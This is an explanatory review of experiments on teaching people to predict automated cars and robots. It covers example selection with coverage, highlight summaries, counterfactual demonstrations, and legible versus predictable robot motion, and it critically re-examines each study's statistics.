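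One-sided examples may also help as much as they harm. In the same imaginary case, people who have seen only merging behind will be right at least half the time when the car merges behind, even if they have to guess between the two versions of that strategy. Their average accuracy over the two tests is then at least 25%, no worse than guessing. The experiment tested each strategy once, but a real car may merge behind nine times out of ten. Its passengers would then predict most merges correctly, but would be badly wrong when it used the other strategy.

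It may also be reasonable to conclude that the car always merges behind, since a more cautious car might do so in every scene. Huang and colleagues taught only one objective, under which the car used both strategies, so this conclusion was always wrong in their study. People who know that somebody chose the examples to teach them about the car have even more reason to expect the examples to include any important manoeuvre.

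### Adding coverage to the choice of examples

A set of examples has coverage if it includes at least one example of every strategy that the robot can adopt. To get it, Huang and colleagues changed what the program maximises to

P(θ* | examples) + ν × (number of different strategies shown)

where θ* is the true set of weights. The factor ν is 0 for as long as another example can noticeably raise the first term. It then becomes 1, and the program starts adding strategies that the learner has not seen. For each missing strategy, it still uses the model of the learner to pick the most informative scene.

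The program therefore teaches the objective first and then fills in the missing strategies. It adds an example of merging ahead even if a perfect learner could already predict when the car would do that.

In a follow-up, Huang and colleagues recruited 63 people for two new groups and kept 53. One group saw examples that the program had chosen in this way, using the best approximate model. The other saw eight scenes, one picked at random for each strategy in the table of situations, including the two without interaction. These scenes provided coverage but were chosen without a model of the learner. Huang and colleagues compared both groups with earlier participants who had seen either the best model's examples without coverage or the random scenes.

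The group with both coverage and the model did best of the four. It did significantly better than the random group (p = .049), while the group with coverage alone did not (p = .159). Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage and the right model together give a significant advantage, but caution that they had not corrected for multiple hypotheses.

The table applies the Bonferroni correction to the four comparisons between pairs of groups.

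| Comparison | Reported p | Corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best model and exact inference | .025 | .10 |
| Best model and random scenes | .23 | .92 |
| Coverage with best model and random scenes | .049 | .20 |
| Coverage without a model and random scenes | .159 | .64 |

None of the corrected p-values is below .05. Bonferroni's correction is strict, but a less strict one would not make any result significant, because it would still multiply the smallest p-value by four.

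Only one of the two coverage groups beat the random group significantly. This doesn't show that the model of the learner helped, because the two coverage groups may have differed very little from each other. Huang and colleagues report no direct comparison between them, or between the best model with coverage and the same model without it.

They do report an overall test of coverage across the four groups, with F(1,107) = 1.82 and p = .07. These figures don't match, because an F of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .18. For a test like this, F is the square of another statistic, t, and a t of 1.82 does give .07. Most likely, somebody wrote F in place of t, and F should be about 3.3. Huang repeats the figures in the dissertation, in a chapter that draws on both the 2017 paper and its 2019 journal version. Even if .07 is right, the result isn't significant at the usual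 .05 level.

Adding coverage also changed more than the number of strategies shown. Six of the eight scenes in the group with coverage alone involved an interaction with the other car, while a random set has fewer than three on average. If those participants did better, it may have been just because more of their examples were informative. A cleaner experiment would show two groups the same number of merging, braking and tailgating scenes, with one group seeing both strategies in each situation and the other seeing only one. It would also need several objectives, including one under which the car always merges behind.

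Huang, Held and colleagues stressed the importance of coverage before the 2017 paper, in a workshop abstract called *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*. They also proposed combining coverage with a model of noisy inference. But the abstract contains no figures, so it doesn't provide separate evidence that coverage works.

### Why people might need to see both strategies

In the abstract of the journal version, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples, and they propose a stronger one. In this hybrid model, people consult both the objective they have inferred and their memory of similar scenes:

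P(trajectory) ∝ min(support from the objective, support from memory)

Because the model takes the smaller of the two values, people expect a trajectory only if both sources support it.

Suppose a passenger has seen the car merge behind but never ahead. In a new scene, the objective they inferred assigns 0.6 to merging ahead and 0.4 to merging behind. Their memory of merging scenes assigns 0 to merging ahead and 0.5 to merging behind. The smaller value is 0 for merging ahead and 0.4 for merging behind, so the passenger is certain that the car will merge behind, although the objective favours merging ahead.

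Huang compared the models with participants' confidence in each of the four options, averaged over each group. Models that used only the objective had correlations of 0.34 to 0.40 with these ratings, and a model that used only memory had one of 0.40. Hybrid models, which combined the two, ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, so the best of them explained the ratings considerably better than either did alone. But Huang added the memory component because of the harm from one-sided examples, then tested it on ratings from the same experiments, so the improvement may be smaller with new participants.

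The hybrid model also cannot describe how people predict the car's behaviour in a completely new kind of situation, such as the first roundabout they see it enter. Its memory component counts only scenes from the same class, so if a passenger has never seen one, every trajectory gets zero support from memory and therefore zero overall. The model can still describe how people who have seen the car merge predict a merge with different distances and speeds.

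Another explanation is that people infer an objective but leave out one of its features. Huang simulated learners who ignored acceleration but had the right weights for everything else. In half of the scenes chosen for teaching, the trajectory they considered best differed from the one the car took, and in 21% of the scenes it followed a different strategy. For learners who ignored turning, the figures were 50% and 14%.

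Reasoning from such an objective could not produce the right prediction in those scenes. An example of the missing strategy could still help, because a person can remember what the car did without being able to explain it. Huang suspects that the real participants overlooked acceleration, since they watched the car on video. They would have felt hard braking in a driving simulator that moves the seat.

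If people rely on memory, teaching them requires examples of each strategy in each kind of situation. If they have missed a feature, it may be enough to tell them that the car's objective penalises hard braking, which they could then apply to strategies they have not seen. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, because participants received examples but no description of the features.

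### Three meanings of "needed"

In principle, an observer does not need to see every strategy to identify the objective. The exact learner identified it from one scene, which can show only one strategy. This depends on the learner knowing the right features. In Huang's simulations, an exact learner that ignored acceleration or turning could learn the correct weights for the other features from almost no set of examples, because the car's trajectory was often not the best one under those weights and the learner ruled them out.

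Seeing both strategies probably helps people. The pattern of mistakes after one-sided examples is strong and makes psychological sense, and the group with coverage and the best model did better than any other. But the experiment does not show how large the benefit is, whether it would appear with another objective, or whether people need coverage at all. Some might predict an unseen strategy correctly if they understood the features better, or if somebody told them that the strategy exists.

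Seeing every strategy is not enough for people to predict well. Huang and colleagues plotted the groups' average scores on an axis that ends at 1.5, so even the best group scored far below the maximum of 7. If people always reported a confidence of 5, an average score of 1.5 would mean they were right 65% of the time.

Coverage is also logically insufficient, because knowing both strategies doesn't tell an observer when the robot switches between them. For example, an observer might see the delivery robot take a two-step detour around one mud square, and later drive through another rather than take a twenty-step detour. These examples cover both strategies, but they are compatible with any penalty for mud between 2 and 20, so the observer can't tell what the robot will do if the detour takes ten steps. If the robot had instead refused a four-step detour, as in the earlier example, the range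 would be only 2 to 4, which is precise enough for any single mud square.

Both pairs of examples have the same coverage, but the second is much more informative because its scenes are close to the switching point. This is a good reason to combine coverage with a model of the learner, as Huang and colleagues did, although their statistics do not show that the combination works better than coverage alone.

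### Listing the strategies of a real vehicle

Guaranteeing that observers see every strategy requires knowing what all the strategies are. Huang and colleagues could list them because their highway had one other car and two possible goals. They sorted the scenes and trajectories with hand-picked rules. Huang notes that it is impossible to enumerate the traffic situations an automated car may encounter.

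The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of other road users. With three cars in the right lane, the automated car can merge into any of four gaps. If it meets ten pedestrians and cyclists, and can pass before or after each of them, there are 1,024 combinations. People would group these into fewer strategies, perhaps only two, waiting and going first. It is easy to show a passenger both, but seeing each once teaches the passenger very little about when the car will wait and when it will go first.

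Huang suggests that a computer could find the strategies by grouping trajectories with similar feature totals. But the features in the highway experiment would be poor at separating the strategies people care about. Acceleration and departure from the initial speed are both squared, so speeding up and slowing down by the same amount give the same totals. The measure of closeness to the other car also doesn't distinguish between being in front of it and being behind it. Merging ahead of the car and merging behind it could therefore end up in the same group.

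Huang also suggests using homotopy classes. Two trajectories belong to the same class if one can gradually change into the other without passing through an obstacle. This works well for merging, because a merge ahead of another car can't change into a merge behind it without the cars colliding along the way. But braking gently and braking hard behind the same car belong to the same class, and a passenger who expects one will still be alarmed by the other.

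Engineers could also collect strategies from recordings of the vehicle, but they can't be sure of having found them all. If they watch n randomly chosen scenes without seeing a new strategy, they can be 95% confident only that new ones occur in fewer than about 3/n of scenes. After 3,000 such scenes, new strategies could still appear in one scene in a thousand, which is about ten times a day for a fleet that goes through 10,000 scenes a day. Software updates can add strategies too. A list of the manoeuvres of Waymo's cars made in early August 2025 probably wouldn't have included pulling around a stopped school bus because the car treated the bus as an obstacle.

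However, observers may not need to see every strategy to avoid the harm that Huang and colleagues found. Participants did worst when they had seen one strategy in a situation but not its alternative. If that pattern holds up, a developer who shows passengers the car merging behind should also show it merging ahead, and showing no merging at all would do less harm than showing only one of the two.

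## Later experiments on teaching people to predict a robot

Even the best-taught participants in the 2017 highway experiment were far from perfect at predicting the car. Researchers have since added tests and feedback, and have tried other ways of choosing examples. Some choose moments when a wrong action would most lower the robot's score on its objective, and others choose examples that narrow down the possible weights in that objective.

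### Showing the decisions that matter most

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compared their method to the videos that scouts make of promising athletes. Their program watches an agent play many games and rates the importance of each state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is again the agent's estimate of future reward, and the maximum and minimum are over all the actions available in state s. A state has little importance if a car can take either of two turns and arrive at about the same time, but more if the wrong choice means missing a motorway exit, which can cause a long delay. The program then makes a summary from short clips around the five most important states.

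Participants watched summaries of agents that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games of Pacman, and chose which of two agents should play for them. In the first experiment, 40 people picked the better agent more often after seeing highlights than after seeing random clips or the opening of a game. Openings were particularly misleading because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, a version of the program that avoids similar clips improved choices further, but only when people were choosing between the two weakest agents.

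Participants weren't reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In the first experiment, highlights made them more accurate than random clips did when they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues used a similar measure, the value of the best action minus the average value of all actions. They called a state critical if this difference exceeded a threshold.

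The two measures can rank states differently. Suppose a car has four possible actions, with values of 10, 9, 9 and −50 in one state and 10, −20, −20 and −20 in another. HIGHLIGHTS gives the first state an importance of 60 and the second 30. The critical-states measure gives them 15.5 and 22.5, so it ranks the second state higher, where only one action is good. A clip of the first state would mostly show the car avoiding one very bad action.

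In the main critical-states study, 60 people judged two neural networks that steered a car on a simulated highway. The networks crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps, but the one with less training failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw each network in ten critical states, in random states, or in one minute of continuous driving. They then said how likely they would be to take control in a series of test scenes.

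Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse network than from the better one. But they were less likely than the other groups to take control from either network in scenes where the choice of action mattered, including two that the worse network couldn't handle. Critical states helped people tell the networks apart, but may also have made them trust the worse one too much.

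These experiments measured whether people could choose a good agent or knew when to intervene. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes that the earlier studies focused mainly on how capable people thought an agent was and whether they should trust it. Someone can choose the better Pacman player because it gets eaten less often, without being able to predict which way it will turn next.

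Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested prediction in a new setting in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their agent learned to reach a goal in a grid of connected rooms, always starting from the same room. A well-trained agent may take nearly the same path every time, so someone who watches even its most important moments may learn nothing about what it would do in a room it never enters.

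To get around this, they had a second program steer the agent to different parts of the grid, then let it continue by itself. Participants saw ten clips of this kind, ten clips containing critical states, or ten random clips. The experimenters then started the agent in another room. Participants picked which of three videos showed its behaviour and, in a separate task, predicted whether it would reach the goal. Those who had seen the clips made by steering scored better than the others on one of the two tasks.

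This extends coverage from strategies to places. It works best if the designers can steer the robot to the kinds of places where it will later operate. Frost and colleagues don't expect it to help much if the robot's movements have different effects everywhere in the new setting, as they might on an icy floor.

### Showing examples that narrow the weights

An important decision may reveal little about a robot's trade-offs. Almost any sensible objective would make a car brake for a pedestrian, so seeing it brake rules out very few sets of weights. The delivery robot's two-step detour puts a lower limit on the penalty for mud, but if the detour and the direct route are its only options, the decision has an importance of just 1. A highlights program would tend to leave out close decisions like this one, although they are often the best examples for teaching weights.

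Such examples help only if people use them to infer weights. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) chose some examples to suit a simulated learner that infers rewards and others to suit one that copies what the agent did in similar states. They showed 147 people one kind or the other and asked them to predict the agent's actions in nine new states.

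About half of these people saw a grid world in which the colour of each square determined its reward. The rest saw an agent choosing among four treatments for simulated HIV patients on the basis of six blood measurements. (The experimenters disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements.)

| Task | People's accuracy | Guessing | Simulated learners with examples chosen for them |
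|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 33–45% | 25% | 67–78% |
| Grid world | 37–38% | 20% | 78–100% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described copying similar cases, and only one described inferring what the agent was trying to achieve. Participants predicted correctly 45% of the time when the examples were chosen for a learner that copies, and 33% of the time when they were chosen for a learner that infers rewards. So people seem to copy more often when they don't understand how actions affect the world, and these participants probably didn't understand the effects of the treatments.

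In the grid world, the 20 participants (27%) who described reasoning about rewards got 66% of their predictions right, while the 11 (15%) who described copying got 27% right. These groups were small, and those who reasoned about rewards may have paid more attention. Which examples people saw made no significant difference in this task.

Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by colour. Telling people which features matter therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use only those. The simulated learners considered only the right features, which may partly explain why they did so much better. Teaching methods that work in simulation may work less well on people. This may apply to a method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) that chooses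 demonstrations to suit a user's beliefs, which has not yet been tested on people.

### What makes a prediction hard

In 2022, Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 216 people to test examples that narrow the range of possible weights, and analysed the results of 212. Participants learned about robots in three kinds of grid world. One robot, for example, could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each later step. The experimenters told participants the features but not the weights, and replaced objects such as mud and skateboards with coloured shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about those objects.

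After five to seven demonstrations in each kind of world, participants drew the robot's path in six new environments. They drew a best path in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones.

Lee and colleagues rate a test as harder when fewer of the objectives that the learner still believes possible would lead to the right path. In their terms, a harder test has less overlap between the learner's beliefs and the behaviour equivalence class of the right path.

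Suppose an observer has seen the delivery robot take a two-step detour around one mud square but not a ten-step one. The observer can conclude that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 10 points. The true penalty is 3, so the robot will drive through the mud in all the following tests.

| Extra steps to avoid one mud square | Costs that give the right prediction | Share of the observer's range |
|---|---|---|
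| 12 | 2 to 10 | 100% |
| 8 | 2 to 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 2 to 4 | 25% |

The test with a four-step detour is the hardest because the robot would take the detour under most of the mud penalties that the observer considers possible. Someone who already knew that the penalty was less than 4 would find the test easy, so difficulty depends on the learner as well as the environment.

To rank the tests by difficulty, the researchers assumed that every participant who had watched the demonstrations knew only whether each feature was good or bad. The ranking matched people's results well, but it doesn't show what any of them believed. Hard tests may also have required more planning, since an environment where few objectives lead to the right path probably has several routes with similar scores. If so, some people may have failed them despite knowing the weights well enough.

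Participants did have some sense of which tests were hard. Their confidence fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.36.

#### Examples that contradict expectations

Half of the participants saw counterfactual examples, chosen to contradict what they probably expected. To choose each one, the program sampled sets of weights that the learner might still believe, worked out which path each set would lead the learner to expect, and picked the demonstration that would rule out the most sets. These examples raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%. They made no significant difference to accuracy over all tests.

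It makes sense that they helped on hard tests, where most of the objectives a learner still thinks possible give the wrong answer. Only an example that contradicts those objectives can correct the learner. The harm on easy tests is harder to explain, but a second part of the experiment suggests a reason. For half of the people in each group, the program introduced the features gradually, starting with demonstrations that involved only two of them.

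| Examples | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 91% | 39% |
| Baseline | Yes | 88% | 35% |
| Counterfactual | No | 75% | 42% |
| Counterfactual | Yes | 91% | 45% |

The harm on easy tests came only from the group that saw counterfactual examples without a gradual introduction. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few counterfactual examples differed too much from what people expected and were hard to grasp. The table supports this, because people who started with two features had no such trouble. The order and pace of the examples seem to matter for people, even though in theory all four sets narrowed the possible weights equally by the end and would have taught an exact learner the same thing.

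The group that received counterfactual examples and a gradual introduction did best or tied for best on both kinds of test. Its participants also reported the most mental effort, and its lead across all tests combined was small and not statistically significant.

### Tests, feedback and mistakes

In 2024, Lee and colleagues added tests to the lessons so that the teacher could tell when a student had fallen behind. Their experiment used the delivery and skateboard worlds and had 206 participants. One group only watched demonstrations. A second also took tests and saw the right path after a mistake. The third received a further demonstration aimed at the mistake, followed by more tests until they got one right.

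To choose these extra examples, the program keeps a large collection of possible weights and scores each by how likely the participant is to believe it. After a demonstration, weights that fit it keep their relative scores, while the others lose more the further they are from fitting. A wrong test answer also changes the scores, so the program can detect when a demonstration failed to teach what it was supposed to, whereas the 2022 program assumed that every demonstration had worked.

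Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's path in new environments. Average regret, the gap in score between the robot's best path and the predicted one, was 0.42 for those who only watched and 0.24 for those with the full programme. The group with tests and corrections but no extra examples averaged 0.29, which was not significantly different from either.

Most of the improvement came from the harder skateboard world, where the full programme cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33. To predict the robot's behaviour there, participants had to judge whether the skateboard was worth fetching, which depends on how far away it is and how far the robot has to go afterwards.

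The typical number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group, so the full programme's better results weren't just due to its length. But the people who only watched never practised drawing a path before the final tests, so the others may have improved partly by getting better at planning, not only by learning the weights better. Either would help someone predict a robot, but a developer deciding what to teach would need to separate the two effects.

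People who had the full programme rated their own understanding no higher than the others did. In the skateboard world, participants who got tests and corrections without extra examples found the teaching less usable than those who only watched, and some of them wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Asking passengers whether they understand a car may therefore be a poor way to check whether a lesson worked.

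#### Learning from wrong paths

Studies of mathematics teaching have found that students remember more if they explain and correct wrong answers. Narayan tried this with the same two robots in a thesis dated May 2025 and posted in August 2026. One group of participants predicted paths during the lesson, and a second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. Where possible, the wrong path was the most common mistake earlier participants had made in the same environment.

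Of the 39 participants, 30 returned a day or so later for a second set of tests. Neither explaining nor correcting wrong paths had a significant effect on accuracy or regret on either day. The thesis's abstract suggests that both improved retention, based on trends that could easily be due to chance (p = .59 for the change in correct answers and p = .23 for the change in regret). With only 8 to 12 people left in each group, the study could also have missed a real benefit. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

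Of the 25 people who had to give explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, and only 2 mostly referred to earlier examples. One participant wrote that fetching a green object would lengthen the journey too much to be "worth it". Those who reasoned about costs generally predicted best, although one person whose explanations fitted none of the categories did about as well or better.

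In both this study and Lage and colleagues' grid world study, people reasoned about rewards more often than they copied, and did better when they did so. People who are good at these puzzles may also be more likely to think about trade-offs, so teaching everyone to reason this way might not improve their predictions. The lessons were also designed around trade-offs, which probably encouraged people to write about them.

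### Showing people what an update changed

Someone who has learned to predict a robot may have to learn again after a software update. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if an update has made an agent better or worse. The agent moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants knew how many points each outcome was worth. They corrected the agent's moves and then decided whether to accept an updated version. The experimenters warned them that updates could make the agent worse.

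One group saw the old and new versions side by side on the board where they had made their corrections. Another saw them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A third saw a random board, and a fourth saw no demonstration. After exclusions, 280 people remained.

When an update made the agent worse on average over 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference correctly rejected the update 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected rejected the update only 42.0% of the time. They may have seen the agent fix the mistake they had pointed out and assumed that it had improved elsewhere too. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

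Participants could have chosen correctly without learning to predict either version. The version that does better on the board with the largest difference will often do better on average too, so picking the winner of that one demonstration is a good rule. To test prediction, the experimenters would have had to ask what the new version would do on an unseen board.

The method could still help people learn about an update. Before Waymo's August 2025 release, a program that compared the old and new software in simulation might have found that they behaved differently after stopping for a school bus, which clips of ordinary driving wouldn't have revealed. But the program could have found this only if the simulator included stopped school buses.

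### How far grid worlds can speak for real robots

The delivery world in these studies had just 12 squares, and the skateboard world had 30. Participants knew the features, and the robot always took a best path. In Lee and colleagues' 2022 study, participants could also watch the demonstrations again before the tests. Even under these conditions, people got only 40% of the hard tests right, so it would be surprising if they could work out the exact path of a real car in a close case.

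More features would make the task harder, partly because there would be more trade-offs to learn. Three features have only two independent trade-offs, since knowing how A compares with B and B with C also tells you how A compares with C. The highway car's five features have four. A bigger problem is that one scene can involve all of them at once. Lee and colleagues suggest that one reason introducing features gradually had no significant effect on its own may be that three features are too few to show what teaching can do.

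Methods for choosing examples also have to work for more complicated robots. To narrow the weights, a program must find the best path in many environments for many possible objectives, which takes much more computation on a road than on a small grid. HIGHLIGHTS needs only the agent's own estimates. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used it for a simulated highway partly for this reason, and notes that some other methods don't scale well to a task of that complexity. So the methods easiest to use on realistic robots have the least evidence of helping people predict behaviour.

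*Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) points out that even an experienced driver has never considered many of the situations a self-driving car could meet, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front. It also cites research showing that people have a limited ability to "run" their mental models of a system to predict what it will do. Better examples can improve a person's mental model without making it easier to run.

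Grid worlds may also make prediction harder than it is on a road. A driver who sees a car slow down beside a gap in traffic can draw on years of watching other drivers, but Lee and colleagues used coloured shapes to remove this kind of help. Passengers and pedestrians also rarely need to predict a car's exact path, whereas one wasted step was enough to fail a test in the 2022 study. However, familiarity with human drivers can mislead people if the car makes different trade-offs.

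The link between difficulty and accuracy is more likely to carry over than the percentages, because any robot that makes trade-offs has points at which its choice switches. Lee and colleagues gave everyone equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tests, so the average accuracy of about 66% is a poor guide to accuracy on a typical journey. Close decisions are probably rarer on a road, since even in the highway experiment the other car made no difference in most environments.

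## Predictable motion and legible motion

In Lee and colleagues' lessons, participants knew where the delivery robot was going and had to predict how it would get there. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor, or a car at a junction, often has to work out the goal from the start of a movement instead. A robot's motion can't always be both predictable and legible, as Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) define these terms in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Predictable motion matches the expectations of people who already know the goal, while legible motion lets people who don't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

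### From goal to motion and from motion to goal

Both definitions rely on a cost C that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. C describes the observer's expectation, so it may differ from the robot's own objective. An observer who knows the goal G expects the cheapest trajectory most, but doesn't completely rule out slightly costlier ones:

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C(ξ))

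An observer who doesn't know the goal reasons the other way, much as in Baker and colleagues' inverse planning. If the robot has moved from its starting point S to a point Q, then

P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) × P(G)

where V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest way from Q to G. The square brackets contain the size of the detour: how much more the robot will have spent by the time it reaches G, at best, than if it had taken the cheapest path from the start. A goal becomes less probable as the detour grows. Strictly, the observer should add up over every way the robot could continue. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use only the cheapest continuation as an approximation.

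A trajectory's legibility is the average probability of the true goal G* during the movement:

legibility(ξ) = Σ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) / Σ f(t)

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t. The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. This gives early moments the most weight, because by the end anyone can see what the robot has reached.

### Two bottles on a table

Suppose two bottles stand 60 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 15 cm to the left and one 15 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the right one, and an observer initially thinks either bottle is equally likely to be the target. Let C be 1 point for every 10 cm of path.

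The hand could go straight to the bottle. It could bend slightly, moving first to a point directly in front of the right bottle and then straight ahead, or swing 45 cm out to the right and come back. In the table, the hand always moves forward at the same rate. The legibility score uses three moments, with a weight of 6 at the start, 4 at one third of the way and 2 at two thirds of the way.

| Path | Length | Predictability compared with the straight path | Probability of the right bottle after one third | After two thirds | Legibility |
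|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 62 cm | 1 | 59% | 76% | 0.57 |
| Slight bend | 65 cm | 0.73 | 73% | 83% | 0.63 |
| Wide swing | 99 cm | 0.02 | 90% | 92% | 0.70 |

After a third of the slight bend, the hand is 40 cm from the right bottle and 50 cm from the left one. This 10 cm difference is worth 1 point, so the right bottle has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. On the straight path, which is 3 cm shorter, the distances at that stage are about 41 and 45 cm, so the observer can infer much less about the goal.

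Whether predictable and legible motion conflict depends on the scene. If a third bottle stood between these two and the robot were reaching for it, a curve to either side would suggest an outer bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the straight path would then be both the most legible and the most predictable. The two also coincide when efficient motion towards one goal would make no sense for any other. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) makes this observation about a robot heading for one end of a corridor.

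### How early people recognised the goal

To test these definitions, Dragan and Srinivasa made videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. Each made one reach that scored higher for predictability and one that scored higher for legibility. The experiment had 432 participants, recruited online.

Some participants, who knew the goal, drew the path they expected and then rated how well each video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. Reaches with higher predictability scores were rated 0.8 points higher on average, but this difference accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. The difference was clear for the dot and absent for HERB. For the person, Dragan and Srinivasa treat it as significant although they print p = 0.28, probably a misprint for 0.028.

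They then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach and got five different answers, so no single motion could have been predictable to all of them. One thought its large hand would come from the right to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

Other participants weren't told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. They scored zero for a wrong answer and more for a right answer the earlier they gave it. The average was 6.75 for the legible reaches and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. This effect was small too. People watching the human reach legibly were accurate but slow to answer, perhaps because they expect human movement to look a certain way and lose confidence when it doesn't. Drivers may have similarly firm expectations of how cars move.

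The benefit was larger when people had to act on their guess. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to fetch the ingredients that went with it. When the cups were close together, people recognised the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but there was no difference when the cups were far apart.

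Even with the cups close together, legible motion didn't significantly shorten the whole task. Some participants guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected, although it was less efficient. In a follow-up, 16 people watched videos without having to guess a goal, and they chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. The tea-makers apparently came to see the motion that helped them as the natural one. Asking people afterwards whether they expected a robot's movement is therefore a poor test of whether they could have predicted it.

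### When exaggeration goes too far

The wide swing has the highest legibility score in the table, and an even wider one would score higher. This is a flaw in the model, which assumes that the robot must be reaching for one of the two bottles. An observer might also consider the possibility that the hand is doing something else, and give it a fixed weight of 0.1, where a perfectly direct reach for a bottle has a weight of 1. The right bottle's probability is then still 66% after a third of the slight bend, but only 19% after a third of the wide swing, when "something else" is at 79%.

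In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limit the cost of a legible trajectory. To find a suitable limit, they showed people a dot moving along seven paths, from the lowest-cost path to a very exaggerated one. The 2014 paper reports 297 usable answers. Legibility rose as the limit increased to 40 on their cost scale, then levelled off. It didn't fall significantly even at 320, but most people who saw that path either answered almost immediately or waited until the end.

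In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path, named the goal and rated their confidence, which counted against them if they were wrong. They did better with the limit at 40 than at 320. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for this comparison, but its t of 2.43 would give about .02 before any correction.) At 320, they were also significantly more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

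Newer planners make the amount of exaggeration easier to adjust. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes some that use diffusion models, a kind of generative model, to produce motion anywhere from ambiguous to distinct. The designer still has to find out how much exaggeration people will accept in a given situation.

### Getting used to a robot's motion

If people don't expect a robot's motion, engineers can change the motion or try to change what people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa tried the second approach in their familiarisation study. Online participants watched HERB reach for a bottle placed at 13 different spots on a table. Before and after this, they picked which of three videos of HERB reaching in a given situation matched their expectation.

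Twenty-five people improved from 62% to 77% correct for motion from a standard planner. They did well when the experimenters changed the arm's starting position or added an obstacle. They didn't improve when the bottle was in either of two new places at the limits of the task.

The second experiment used a robot whose planner still minimised movement and kept away from obstacles, but penalised wrist movement more and shoulder movement less, which is the reverse of how people reach. With training, accuracy rose only from 34% to 48%. Even after training, in tests where one of the wrong options came from the standard planner, more people chose that option (48%) than the right one (43%).

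Participants' accuracy was no better after 21 examples than after 13, and it was lower after 29. They were in effect trying to learn a new set of weights on the robot's joints, without having been told that these weights were what mattered. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) proposes adding contrasting examples to this kind of training, an idea similar to Lee and colleagues' counterfactual demonstrations.

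Familiarity also made people bolder. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they felt they safely could while it reached for an object. After the training they stood about 19 cm closer. Their average position was then about right, but half of them were too close.

### Knowing the destination and knowing the trade-offs

A passenger who knows only which lane a car is heading for can't tell whether it will merge ahead of or behind the car beside it. A following driver, by contrast, may know that the car drives defensively but not whether it is leaving at the next exit. That driver can predict that the car will probably merge behind the one beside it if it changes lanes, but not whether it will change lanes.

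*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats a robot's goal and the weights in its objective as unknowns that people can infer by the same rule. The robot exaggerates its path to make its goal clear, but relies on well-chosen scenes to make its weights clear, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

These two kinds of communication can interfere with each other. An observer who takes the slight bend towards the right bottle as the robot's optimal path will look for something in its objective to explain the extra 3 cm. They may conclude that it avoids the left bottle, and then expect it to stay well away from other bottles too. To avoid this mistake, they have to know that the robot is also trying to be understood. Goyal and colleagues' planner, for example, adds a legibility term to the function it minimises, so an observer unaware of this term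 has an incomplete idea of the objective.

An observer who makes wrong assumptions about a robot's trade-offs can also draw wrong conclusions about its goal. If a car moves to the right of its lane to signal a lane change, a driver who thinks it gives priority to staying away from lorries may conclude that it is only keeping its distance from one.

Dragan also describes a measure for cases where the goal is clear but the route isn't. Called t-predictability, it is the probability an observer would give to the rest of the robot's plan after seeing its first t actions:

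P(actions after t | actions up to t)

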